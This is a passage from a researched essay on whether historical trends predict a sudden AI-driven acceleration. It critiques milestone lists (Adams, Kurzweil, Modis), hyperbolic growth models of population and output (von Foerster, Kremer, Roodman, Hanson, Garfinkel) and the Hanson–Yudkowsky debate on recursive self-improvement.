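An AI system is also easy to copy once it exists, so one success could quickly become millions of workers. But the same is true of all software, and normally each copy replaces a program that was only slightly worse. Copying would therefore enlarge a jump that had already happened rather than cause one. AI Impacts found none of these arguments for a jump convincing but regards the question as open. Its replies rely heavily on past jumps being rare, so they are least persuasive to someone who doubts that the past is the right comparison.

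Shah and colleagues find thresholds the most persuasive reason to expect a jump in AI, but they answer that other technologies also have thresholds and seldom jump. That is a fair point, but thresholds played a part in at least three of the ten largest robust jumps: the transatlantic flight, the missile and the atomic bomb, which needs a critical mass of material. AI could have a similar threshold if employers won't try a system until it is reliable enough to finish a whole job alone. Years of gains in speed and cost might then take effect within months, as gains in aeroplane speed did with the transatlantic flight in 1919. Someone who tracked reliability, speed and cost separately would have a good chance of predicting this.

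## Lists of breakthroughs at shrinking intervals

The Atlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight were each a jump in a single quantity. It is more ambitious to list breakthroughs of every kind and calculate from them when the series will end. The American historian Henry Adams did this before anyone had built an electronic computer.

### Adams and the square roots of history

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his *Education* (1918) headed 1904, Adams started from an estimate that the power people got from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. A ton of coal yielded three or four times as much power at the end of that period as at the beginning, so the tonnage would have grown only 16- to 21-fold. Adams checked the rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean with the help of 30,000 horsepower, and halving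 that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

He then applied the ten-year rate to things he could not measure, including the temperatures that industry used, the discovery of new forces and finally thought. He had no figures for the years before 1820, but he suggested a doubling time of 50 or perhaps 25 years for the eighteenth century, and carried a uniform rate back to 1400 to save trouble. He proposed a formula of squares as a law of mind, with each century's force of attraction being the square of the previous century's, though he conceded that "Any other formula would do as well".

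Doubling every ten years has no end point, so Adams got an end date only when he applied the squares to lengths of time, in an essay dated 1 January 1909 that appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He borrowed the idea of a phase from the physicist Willard Gibbs, who had studied how substances change between forms such as ice, water and steam. Adams believed that human thought changed form in a similar way. A Religious Phase lasted until about 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes opened a Mechanical Phase. An Electric Phase would follow, and then an Ethereal Phase of pure mathematics and metaphysics.

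Under Adams's rule, each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. If the Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, the Religious Phase must have lasted 300², or 90,000. He also considered what would happen if the Mechanical Phase went on for another century.

| Phase | Length in years | Ends | Length with an extra century | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 | 400 | 2000 |
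| Electric | About 17.5 | 1917 | 20 | 2020 |
| Ethereal | About 4 | 1921 | About 4.5 | About 2025 |

The first series would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". Adams did not know what would come next. Thought might stop moving for an indefinitely long time, or people might gain control of cosmic forces. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts him among the forerunners of today's believers in transformative AI and gives his date as 2025 or earlier, but 2025 was the later of his two dates.

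The rule gives different dates depending on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years only if one counts in years. Three hundred years is also 30 decades, whose square root is about 5.5 decades, which would end the Ethereal Phase in 1978. Counting in months would end it in 1905. The phases also never shrink to nothing. After the phase of four years would come phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, then an endless series of about a year each, so Thought reaches its limit in 1921 only because Adams stopped there.

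Adams noticed that making the Mechanical Phase a century longer hardly changes the lengths of the later phases. Thought would therefore reach its limit 20 to 25 years after whichever year one picks for the end of the Mechanical Phase. He thought a physicist might pick 1870, about when the dynamo came into use, which would put the limit around 1890, nineteen years before he wrote the essay.

### Kurzweil's law and his plot

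The best-known modern version is by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that evolution uses the methods it produces at one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up, and that technology continues this process. He also argued that a technology attracts more money as it becomes cheaper, which speeds up its growth further.

Kurzweil held that each technology follows an S-curve rather than improving exponentially for ever: it improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as engineers exhaust its possibilities. Engineers made vacuum tubes smaller until they could go no further, then turned to transistors and later to integrated circuits. If each approach improves performance a thousandfold before it stalls, and a new one always takes over in time, three in a row give a billionfold improvement. A series of S-curves can therefore look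 exponential overall.

His evidence from computing is fairly strong. He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, added a plot of milestones called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line. To address the possible objection that he had picked events to fit the line,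 Kurzweil also plotted fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and these followed much the same line with more scatter.

The law and the plot describe different kinds of growth. According to the law, the time needed for a fundamental change of approach halves every decade. If there is one such change in the first decade, two in the second and four in the third, there will be 512 in the tenth and 1,023 over the whole century. That total is large but finite, and the series has no last date. Kurzweil accordingly wrote that growth rates will remain finite, though so high that people will experience a rupture.

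His statement that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000 follows from the same law. The figure seems to come from counting each decade at the rate reached by its end (20 + 40 + 80 and so on, up to 10,240). If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years.

On the plot, by contrast, the gaps shrink with every event instead of with every decade. That pattern does have an end date.

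### How a list implies an end date

Suppose the next gap lasts T years and each gap after it is a fixed fraction r of the one before. All the remaining gaps then add up to a finite time:

T + Tr + Tr² + Tr³ + … = T ÷ (1 − r)

If the next gap is 100 years and each later one is half as long, the gaps are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the end is 200 years away. Infinitely many breakthroughs would have to happen before then. The time to the end is very sensitive to r, the ratio of each gap to the one before. With r = 0.6 the end is 250 years away, and with r = 0.9 it is 1,000 years away.

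The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled the data behind Kurzweil's fifteen lists. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledges that only twelve of the lists were independent. He supplied all the dates for one list and guessed another entirely, in both cases influenced by the other twelve. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Modis grouped the lists' 302 events into clusters by date and averaged each cluster to produce 28 "canonical milestones". Some of the averages are far from the true dates. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs appears at 55 million years ago, about ten million years too late.

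To turn the milestones into a curve of change, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 were about equally important, so the change at each milestone is a constant divided by the gap that follows it. By this measure, any list with shrinking gaps shows accelerating change, whatever the events were.

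Modis fitted an exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve to the result. The bell-shaped curve shows the rate of growth along an S-curve, which rises, peaks and then falls. Both curves fit the past about equally well, but only the exponential predicts that growth will keep speeding up.

| Milestone | Exponential curve | Bell-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
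| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

On the exponential curve, each gap between milestones is about 0.47 times the one before. If the first gap is the six years from 2009 to 2015, the series ends roughly eleven years after 2009. Modis calculated that milestones would be arriving every six days by 2022, with infinite change less than a year later, and put the uncertainty at more than twenty years. He preferred the other curve, on which change peaked in the 1990s. On that curve, people born in the 1940s would see as many as three milestones in a lifetime, more than anyone before or after them.

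His reasons were that the bell-shaped curve fitted slightly better, that the last point lay closer to it, and that by 2012 nobody could name an obvious milestone for 2009. Modis called the first two reasons weak. The better fit is especially weak evidence, because an exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, and a formula with an extra adjustable number can never fit worse. The missing milestone is better evidence, but only against the exponential curve. Someone extending the list today would probably add large language models, which most people first met in 2022, thirteen years later than the exponential curve predicts and eleven years earlier than the bell-shaped one.

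The last five canonical milestones show how little the method constrains the answer. They are the Renaissance and print (539 years before 2000), the industrial revolution (223), modern physics and electricity (100), DNA and the transistor (50), and the Internet (5). The gaps between them are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. The third gap is 0.41 times the second, and extending the series from 1995 at that ratio puts its end in about 2026. The fourth gap is 0.9 times the third, which puts the end in about 2400. Without the Internet, Modis's list would stop at 1950, and the ratio of 0.41 would put the end in 1984.

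### What memory does to a list

Anyone who compiles such a list knows recent events in more detail than distant ones. That alone can make the listed intervals shrink toward the present, even if breakthroughs have not become more frequent.

Suppose exactly one important event happens every ten years, forever. Someone making a list in 2000 remembers only the events of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years ago, and so on, so the intervals on the list shrink as it approaches 2000. Someone who remembered events the same way in 1500 would have made a list whose intervals shrank as it approached 1500.

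| Years before the compiler | Date on the list of 1500 | Date on the list of 2000 | Gap to the next listed event | Forgotten events in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 220 | 720 | 640 | 63 |
| 640 | 860 | 1360 | 320 | 31 |
| 320 | 1180 | 1680 | 160 | 15 |
| 160 | 1340 | 1840 | 80 | 7 |
| 80 | 1420 | 1920 | 40 | 3 |
| 40 | 1460 | 1960 | 20 | 1 |
| 20 | 1480 | 1980 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 1490 | 1990 | | |

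Both compilers find that each gap is half the one before. Each gap is also half the age of the event it follows, so the points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. With a first gap of T = 640 years and a ratio of r = 0.5, the series ends 1,280 years after the earliest event. That is the year 1500 for the first compiler and 2000 for the second, and each concludes that history is about to reach its climax.

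Any list that thins out in proportion to distance from the present gives the same result, whether or not its gaps halve. If a compiler remembers events from 10, 30, 90 and 270 years ago, each gap is a third as long as the one before it, and the dates still converge on the year of compilation. Real lists are less regular, so their end dates miss the present by some years. Adams's first series ended twelve years after he wrote, and Modis's exponential curve ended a little over twenty years after 2000, the year he treated as the present.

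In an afterthought to his own chapter, Modis wrote that distant events fade from collective memory, and that this alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years.

Fading memory is a less convincing explanation for the oldest entries, since nobody remembers the origin of complex cells. But those entries have a similar problem, because the compilers chose events that led to humans. The first orangutan is a canonical milestone because orangutans are our relatives. The compilers also counted smaller events when those events were closer to them. One entry near the start of the list covers the arrival of plants and vertebrates and the first trees, reptiles and insects, while one near the end covers only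 the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil's answers

Kevin Drum, an American blogger who accepted most of Kurzweil's argument, objected in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) that the plot stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that revolutionary inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. His extension is wide on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 30 years ago to one month ago equals the distance from 10,800 years ago to 30 years ago, a period that covers most of the time since people began to farm.

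Kurzweil replied by email that a line on this kind of plot can't be extended into the future, because the axis shows years before the present on a logarithmic scale and so never reaches zero. A forecast, he said, would need an ordinary time axis and evidence that the trend will not level off. He had included the milestones only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He is right about the axis, but his answer means the plot can't be used to predict a date, even though the title "Countdown to Singularity" implies one.

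The writer Kevin Kelly took Drum's point further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Any straight line on such axes, he argued, points to a singularity at the present moment, whenever the present happens to be. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity arriving in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but anyone alive then would do.)

Kelly's conclusion depends on the effect of memory. If Franklin had used our list, he would have got our date. Someone who took the list of 2000 in the table above and stopped at 1840 would see gaps of 640, 320 and 160 years, and would correctly calculate that the gaps shrink to zero in 2000. Franklin would have got 1800 only from a list of his own, full of eighteenth-century events that we have since dropped. Old lists are therefore the best test of whether the acceleration is real. If events converge on a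 fixed date, compilers from different centuries should roughly agree on it. If each compiler arrives at a date near their own lifetime, as Adams and Modis did, memory is the likelier explanation, though two compilers are too few to decide the matter.

Kelly also objected that no date on a plain exponential curve is special. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that the curve is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but denied that this makes every point on it equally important. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the early Internet doubled three times, from 10,000 computers to 80,000, but three later doublings, from 10 million to 80 million, transformed much of the world. He compared his Singularity to the boundary around a black hole, beyond which an outsider can see very little, and said it was never a point of infinite growth.

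Kurzweil has the stronger argument on this point, because effects do depend on how much of something there is. But the curve alone can't show which level matters. That has to be established separately, as Vinge did by using the power of the human brain. Kurzweil estimated that simulating all regions of a brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At one doubling a year, computers would reach the high estimate less than seven years after the low one. His 2045 date for the Singularity depends on estimates of this sort, not on the milestones.

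### Whether the S-curves have a ceiling of their own

Modis had a further argument, which doesn't depend on lists. He held that natural growth always follows an S-curve, whose simplest form is the logistic:

X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. The rate of growth is proportional both to the growth achieved so far and to the growth still to come. At first the growth still to come hardly changes, so the curve is almost exponential. When growth has reached 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% too high, and Modis thought most people would notice the difference. The ceiling is then about seven times the present level. He found that growth in American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and world population started to change society at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. He concluded that anything already having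 that effect can grow at most another fourteenfold, too little to cause alarm.

The conclusion assumes that nothing can matter much while it is below about a tenth of its ceiling. Modis supported this by comparing young technologies to tree seedlings that rabbits might eat. Computing power doesn't fit this assumption well, because it changed society decades ago and has since grown by far more than a factor of fourteen. Modis was also too quick to see ceilings. He wrote that Internet use in the United States had reached its limit at 72% of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans are now online.

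In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil objected that most of these examples were irrelevant. He argued that the number of people doing anything is bound to level off, and that the number of transistors on a chip applies to only one approach to computing. He considered calculations per second per dollar the right measure, and it had kept rising through several changes of approach. He thought the laws of physics left room for it to improve about another trillionfold.

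Modis answered this too, arguing that a chain of small S-curves itself follows a large one, and that the small curves get shorter as the large one nears its ceiling. He imagined a labourer loading boxes at a computer factory who notices that the product names change three times as often as they used to. Modis calculated that the technology behind those products is about 87% exhausted. If he is right, shrinking intervals can be a sign that a technology is running out, the opposite of how Adams and Kurzweil read them. Kurzweil dismissed the point as irrelevant. The intervals alone could not settle the disagreement, because they fit both accounts.

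Modis's goodness-of-fit argument is strongest for American economic output. Kurzweil had called its growth exponential because the data and the curve were highly correlated. Modis pointed out that any two sloping straight lines are perfectly correlated, even if one is nearly flat and the other nearly vertical. By a better measure, total squared error, the logistic curve fit about three times as well as the exponential (1,112 against 3,250). The logistic curve has one more adjustable parameter, but that alone would not normally improve a fit so much. However, the data cover one country's economy over less than a century, and Kurzweil's law concerns information technology.

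### Acceleration without a date

Measured quantities are better evidence for acceleration than lists of milestones, because they don't depend on what people remember or consider important. Eden notes that some accounts of acceleration measure a quantity, such as computations per dollar, while others order milestones in time. The measured series include estimates of European book output, Adams's coal figures, Kurzweil's 49 machines, economic output, and the falling doubling times of AI test results, though each has other faults.

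Measured acceleration can also stop. If the power from coal had kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown about a thousandfold during the twentieth century. Coal output rose only five- or sixfold, and the world's total energy use, including oil, gas and nuclear power, rose only about tenfold. New sources took over from old ones, as one would expect from Kurzweil's account of successive technologies, but together they did not keep up the old rate of growth. Adams's measurement of the previous sixty years was sound, but he could not tell from it how long the trend would last.

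The milestones may reflect a real acceleration, but they cannot show when it will end. A forecaster who wants a date needs a quantity measured over time, a reason to think it will keep growing, and a level at which something important happens. Vinge took a similar view in a comment printed with Modis's chapter. He admired the cosmic reach of the analysis but wrote that the critical question was how much computation and what software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far.

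## Long-run growth records and the dates drawn from them

Some forecasters have drawn dates from population and economic output instead of milestones. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted a curve to them that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Animals compete for food, so their populations usually grow more slowly as they get crowded. Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster. Their formula gives the population as roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so one that starts in the year 1000 takes about 500 years and one that starts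 in 1900 takes about 64.

Von Foerster and colleagues put the uncertainty at 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek and explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. But the calculation was real, and it avoided one problem with milestone lists, which tend to put the date near the forecaster's own lifetime because memory fades. Von Foerster's team worked out that Charlemagne, with the evidence he could have had, would have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Even if Charlemagne's date had been 300 years too early, it would have fallen nine centuries after his death.

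The table compares their formula with later population figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |

The formula's population estimate for 2000 was still only 13% too high, but by then the formula implied growth of 3.7% a year, while the actual rate was about 1.3%. On the predicted day, the world had a little over eight billion people.

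### Growth that depends on size

The general form of such a curve is:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

Here y is the size of the population or economy, and its growth rate is a·y^b. Growth is exponential if b is zero and hyperbolic if b is above zero. Under this formula, hyperbolic growth from size y₀ makes y infinite after 1/(a·b·y₀^b) years.

With a = 0.03, b = 0.5 and y₀ = 1, growth starts at 3% a year and the quantity becomes infinite after 1/(0.03 × 0.5) years, or about 67. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. The quantity reaches 100 times its original size after 60 years and 10,000 times after 66. At a constant 3%, it would have grown only about sevenfold by year 67.

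Since a·y₀^b is the growth rate at the start, the time left from that point is 1 divided by the product of b and that rate. Anyone can therefore check a predicted date using only b and the growth rate, and halving either one doubles the wait.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) gave an economic explanation for the curve. An idea such as crop rotation can help any number of people at once. For most of history, better ways of producing food led mainly to more people rather than richer people. The larger population then produced more ideas, which allowed it to grow further.

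Kremer tested whether population growth speeds up as population rises, using population estimates going back to one million BC. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Kremer's estimates of b, the exponent relating the growth rate to population size, included 1.03 and, from figures that stop at 1960, 1.22. With b near 1, the growth rate roughly doubles each time the population does, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Kremer was explaining the past, and his model allowed for a later slowdown. But if population had kept growing this way from its 1950s rate of about 1.85% a year, these values of b imply that it would have become infinite between about 1999 and 2007.

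He also compared regions that lost contact with one another when the seas rose after the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology. Europe, Asia and Africa together ranked first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This evidence doesn't depend on ancient population counts, but it covers very few regions.

### Adding chance to the curve

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to world output, the value of everything people produce. His preferred series has 35 estimates between 10,000 BC and 2019. He added random shocks to the model. Each shock changes the level of output from which growth continues, so it affects all later growth. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, which would also delay everything that depends on the wheel.

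Roodman estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. In the median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047, and the probability that this never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes the model is correct. Roodman doesn't believe output can become infinite, and he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, a simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

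The date depends on which data are used. Using annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade moves it to 2073, and using population instead of output moves it to 2175. With the preferred series cut off at 2000, the median date is 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved the date 16 years later, as one would expect if growth had stopped following the curve.

Roodman's estimates imply that an economy of the size reached in 2019 should grow by about 7% a year and double in about nine years. Actual growth in the 2010s was about 3.5% a year, and the latest doubling took 19 years. With his b of 0.55 and the actual growth rate, the model's output becomes infinite in about 2071 instead of 2047. Roodman reports this misfit himself. Output grew faster than the model predicts during the nineteenth century, and since 1960 it has fallen further behind the predictions.

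### A few changes of rate

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the single curve in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), which described history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, or "modes". He used 54 estimates of world output from two million BC onwards, mostly from a series by the economist Brad De Long.

He combined the modes in two ways. The first adds four exponential curves. The second combines three, with extra numbers that set how sharply each mode replaces the one before.

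| Mode | Doubling time, four curves | Became dominant | Doubling time, three curves | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions fit with an average error under 2%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson's models have an advantage in this comparison because each has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has three. A better test is to fit the four-curve model only to data up to 1900. Fitted this way, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and output actually grew 37-fold.

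Hanson preferred the three-curve version, which has since predicted growth less accurately. It treats the industrial revolution as a slow transition that was still under way in 2000. It predicted that by 2020 growth would be halfway between the farming and industrial rates, with output doubling about every 12 or 13 years. Like the hyperbola, it did not predict the slowdown.

In Hanson's account, a long record of gradual growth is compatible with a rapid change. For more than six thousand years after farming became dominant, someone who expected growth to continue at about the usual rate would nearly always have been right, but that record would not have helped them predict the industrial revolution. Good's argument requires only a change of this kind, so someone can accept the gradual-extension view of almost every tool in history and still expect a fast transition to machine intelligence.

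"Fast" here is relative to the previous mode. Farming took a few millennia to replace hunting, and industry took a few centuries to replace farming. In a later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson observes that each transition took less time than one doubling under the previous mode. If the next transition followed this pattern, it would take no more than about 15 years.

Hanson assumed that the next mode of growth would resemble the earlier ones. If growth speeds up by as much as it did before, his preferred model gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when it would begin, he assumed that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before the next begins. Comparison with hunting and farming gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and comparison with the earlier growth of animal brains gave 2072. Other versions of the calculation gave dates from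 1963 to 2162.

Hanson also changed the predicted speed as he revised the work. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) predicted a doubling time between one month and four years. In the final version, Hanson (2000) expected one "measured in days", though he said the evidence suggested this only weakly.

Such instability is unsurprising, because there are only two transitions between economic modes. Hanson added a third by including the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, but brain size is not economic output. Two or three cases can show that the growth rate can change greatly, but they are too few to establish how often it does so or by how much.

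| Work | Data | Form | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 1 to 1958 | Hyperbola | Half the time left | 2026 |
| Kremer | Population from 1 million BC | Hyperbola, with a later slowdown | About halves each time | None given |
| Hanson | Output from 2 million BC | Three or four exponential modes | 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years in the preferred version | Next mode probably within a century |
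| Roodman | Output from 10,000 BC | Hyperbola with random shocks | Falls by about a third each time | 2047 |

### Writing and printing in the record

Neither writing nor printing coincides with a change of growth mode in Hanson's data. The farming mode became dominant well over a thousand years before the first known writing, and the next change came almost three centuries after Gutenberg. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson lists writing and computers among famous innovations that were far less potent than whatever started farming and industry.

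The estimates for the fourth and third millennia BC are a thousand years apart, which is too sparse to show much about the effect of writing. The estimates are a little better for printing. In Roodman's series, growth in world output slowed as printing spread, from 44% in the fifteenth century, partly due to Europe's recovery from the Black Death, to 28% in the sixteenth and 13% in the seventeenth. But these are world figures, and the press was at first a European technology, so they could easily miss an effect like the one Dittmar found in cities.

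A separate study, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), also finds no change in productivity gains when the printing press arrived. It concludes that the gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

Printing may still have helped to start the industrial mode. Hanson tentatively suggested that this mode is distinguished by how networks of specialists share knowledge. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750 and about every 15 years after that, when world output still took around a century to double. In his account, a new mode can grow for a long time inside the old economy before it is large enough to affect total output. Journals depended on printing presses, so the press could have been necessary for industrial growth without speeding up the world economy in its own time. In a plain-language version of his work for Open Philanthropy, Roodman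 includes the press and the Web among the ideas that help other ideas spread.

If AI is another invention like writing or print, Hanson's record gives no reason to expect it to start a new growth mode, but if it is more like farming, growth could speed up enormously. The growth figures cannot show which comparison is right.

### How much of the record is real

Roodman cites a historical database whose compilers put the uncertainty in world population estimates at 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700. The many published estimates are also not independent, since researchers have often copied or adjusted one another's figures.

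Early output is even less certain. For 10,000 BC and earlier, Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person. For most dates before 1500, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. His output figures for ancient times are therefore based mostly on population estimates. The second assumption also makes incomes fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think survivors of the Black Death in Europe became better off.

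Hanson had only two population figures from before 10,000 BC. One, half a million people, seems to come from a mistake in arithmetic. Roodman found that the area and population density given in its source imply 9.65 million. If the corrected figure were right, the population would have fallen by more than half by 10,000 BC, which is hard to reconcile with steady growth among hunters.

Roodman tested how much such errors matter by lowering all his output figures, the oldest most, and then raising them in the same way. The median date moved only to 2050 in the first case and 2043 in the second. This suggests that errors that all run in one direction matter little, but the test does not address whether growth came in bursts that the surviving estimates smooth over.

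Ben Garfinkel made the most detailed case against the hyperbola in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which examined the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy for most of history. He considered the early population estimates too unreliable to support this claim, and argued that the apparent pattern depends heavily on the last few centuries. He also used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, which indicate how many people lived in a region at different times. He concluded that a few separate periods of steady growth could explain the evidence about as well as one continuous acceleration.

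Roodman replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that strict proportionality, or b = 1, is the wrong thing to test, because any b above zero gives accelerating growth and an end date. His own estimate was 0.55. He is right about the mathematics, but the date depends on the size of b. At 3.5% growth, the end is 52 years away if b is 0.55 and 286 years away if b is 0.1. His estimate also depends on the figures that Garfinkel distrusts. When Roodman refitted his model using only the data available before each observation, the calculation often failed for dates before about 1500.

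Another critic in the discussion objected that Garfinkel's alternative was too flexible. Two exponential periods might fit each data set, but the periods differed between data sets, so they did not form a single account of history. The objection has some merit, since anyone can fit an uneven record by adding another period. But the hyperbola's simplicity is an advantage only if it fits the data, and it has not fitted well since 1960.

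*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. That seems fair. The world economy certainly grows faster now than in ancient times, but people disagree about whether one process caused the whole acceleration.

### Why growth left the curve

A writer quoted in *Hyperbolic growth* points out that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%. At Roodman's value of b, three doublings should have tripled the growth rate. The writer considers this fall unprecedented and suggests that the fastest growth may already have happened.

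The clearest explanation is that higher output no longer leads to more people, which breaks the feedback loop in Kremer's theory. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, and birth rates have generally fallen as countries became richer.

Productivity may not even grow exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that it tends to rise by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. Roodman argues, against those who expect steady growth, that standard economic models produce it only because economists build it in. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and he knows of no simple theory that explains why.

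Machines could restore the link between output and the number of workers if they did the work that now requires people. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argued that factories could turn output into machine workers much faster than families and schools can produce human ones. He thought growth would be very fast even if the machines were no cleverer than people. If he is right, the slowdown since the 1960s is weak evidence against another acceleration in growth, because falling birth rates would no longer limit the number of workers.

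## Whether tools that improve tools can run away

Machine workers could also do research, including the research that produces better machine workers. In November 2008, Hanson explored this possibility by imagining a company called UberTool. It would improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve them again, and after a rapid series of rounds be more or less able to take over the world. The closest real-life attempt he could find was Engelbart's.

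Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and for years he led a skilled team that worked this way. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought the conditions for a takeoff driven by tools could hardly have been better, but no takeoff followed. He asked what odds a sensible observer would have given one beforehand.

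In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", part of the collected debate with Hanson and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse does not improve the mind that designs the next mouse. It made people more productive, but not much better at inventing more things of the same kind.

The loop arguably did close outside Engelbart's laboratory, since engineers could not lay out a modern chip, with its billions of transistors, without the previous generation of computers. But this involved a whole industry over decades, and it needed more and more people. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

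### Gains that shrink and gains that grow

A loop in which each improvement leads to another can still produce only a small total gain. Yudkowsky's example was a compiler, the program that translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. If a better compiler makes the people who write it 20% more productive, and each further round of improvement brings a fifth of the previous round's gain, the second round adds 4 percentage points and the third adds 0.8. The total gain can never pass 25%.

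The gains add up like the shrinking gaps on a milestone list, so their total, relative to the first gain, depends on k, the ratio of each gain to the one before. In the compiler example, k is 0.2. If k were 0.9, the total would be ten times the first gain, and if k were 1 or more, the total would have no limit.

Yudkowsky also discussed EURISKO, a program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb, including some for inventing and revising rules. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament in a space-battle game, and won. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a new fleet. But EURISKO then stopped improving, because its changes to itself did not lead to enough further changes. Yudkowsky argued that it had never come close to a human programmer's ability, so there was no reason to expect it to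 keep improving itself.

Hanson replied that many earlier innovations were recursive too. They had widened the range of things people could deliberately improve, which made further improvements possible, yet the economy's growth rate had very rarely changed. He saw no reason to reserve the word "recursive" for changes to the design of a mind. He also found it hard to believe that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive than they were with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools.

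Hanson was right that recursion is common, and Yudkowsky's own arithmetic shows that recursion alone is not enough for a runaway. But in most of the historical loops Hanson had in mind, people did the designing. Those loops are weaker evidence about the size of k once a machine designs its successor, because a machine's ability to design can improve from one version to the next in a way that a human brain's cannot.

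### The feedback model

Economists express the same threshold in a formula for research:

dA/dt ∝ R^λ · A^φ
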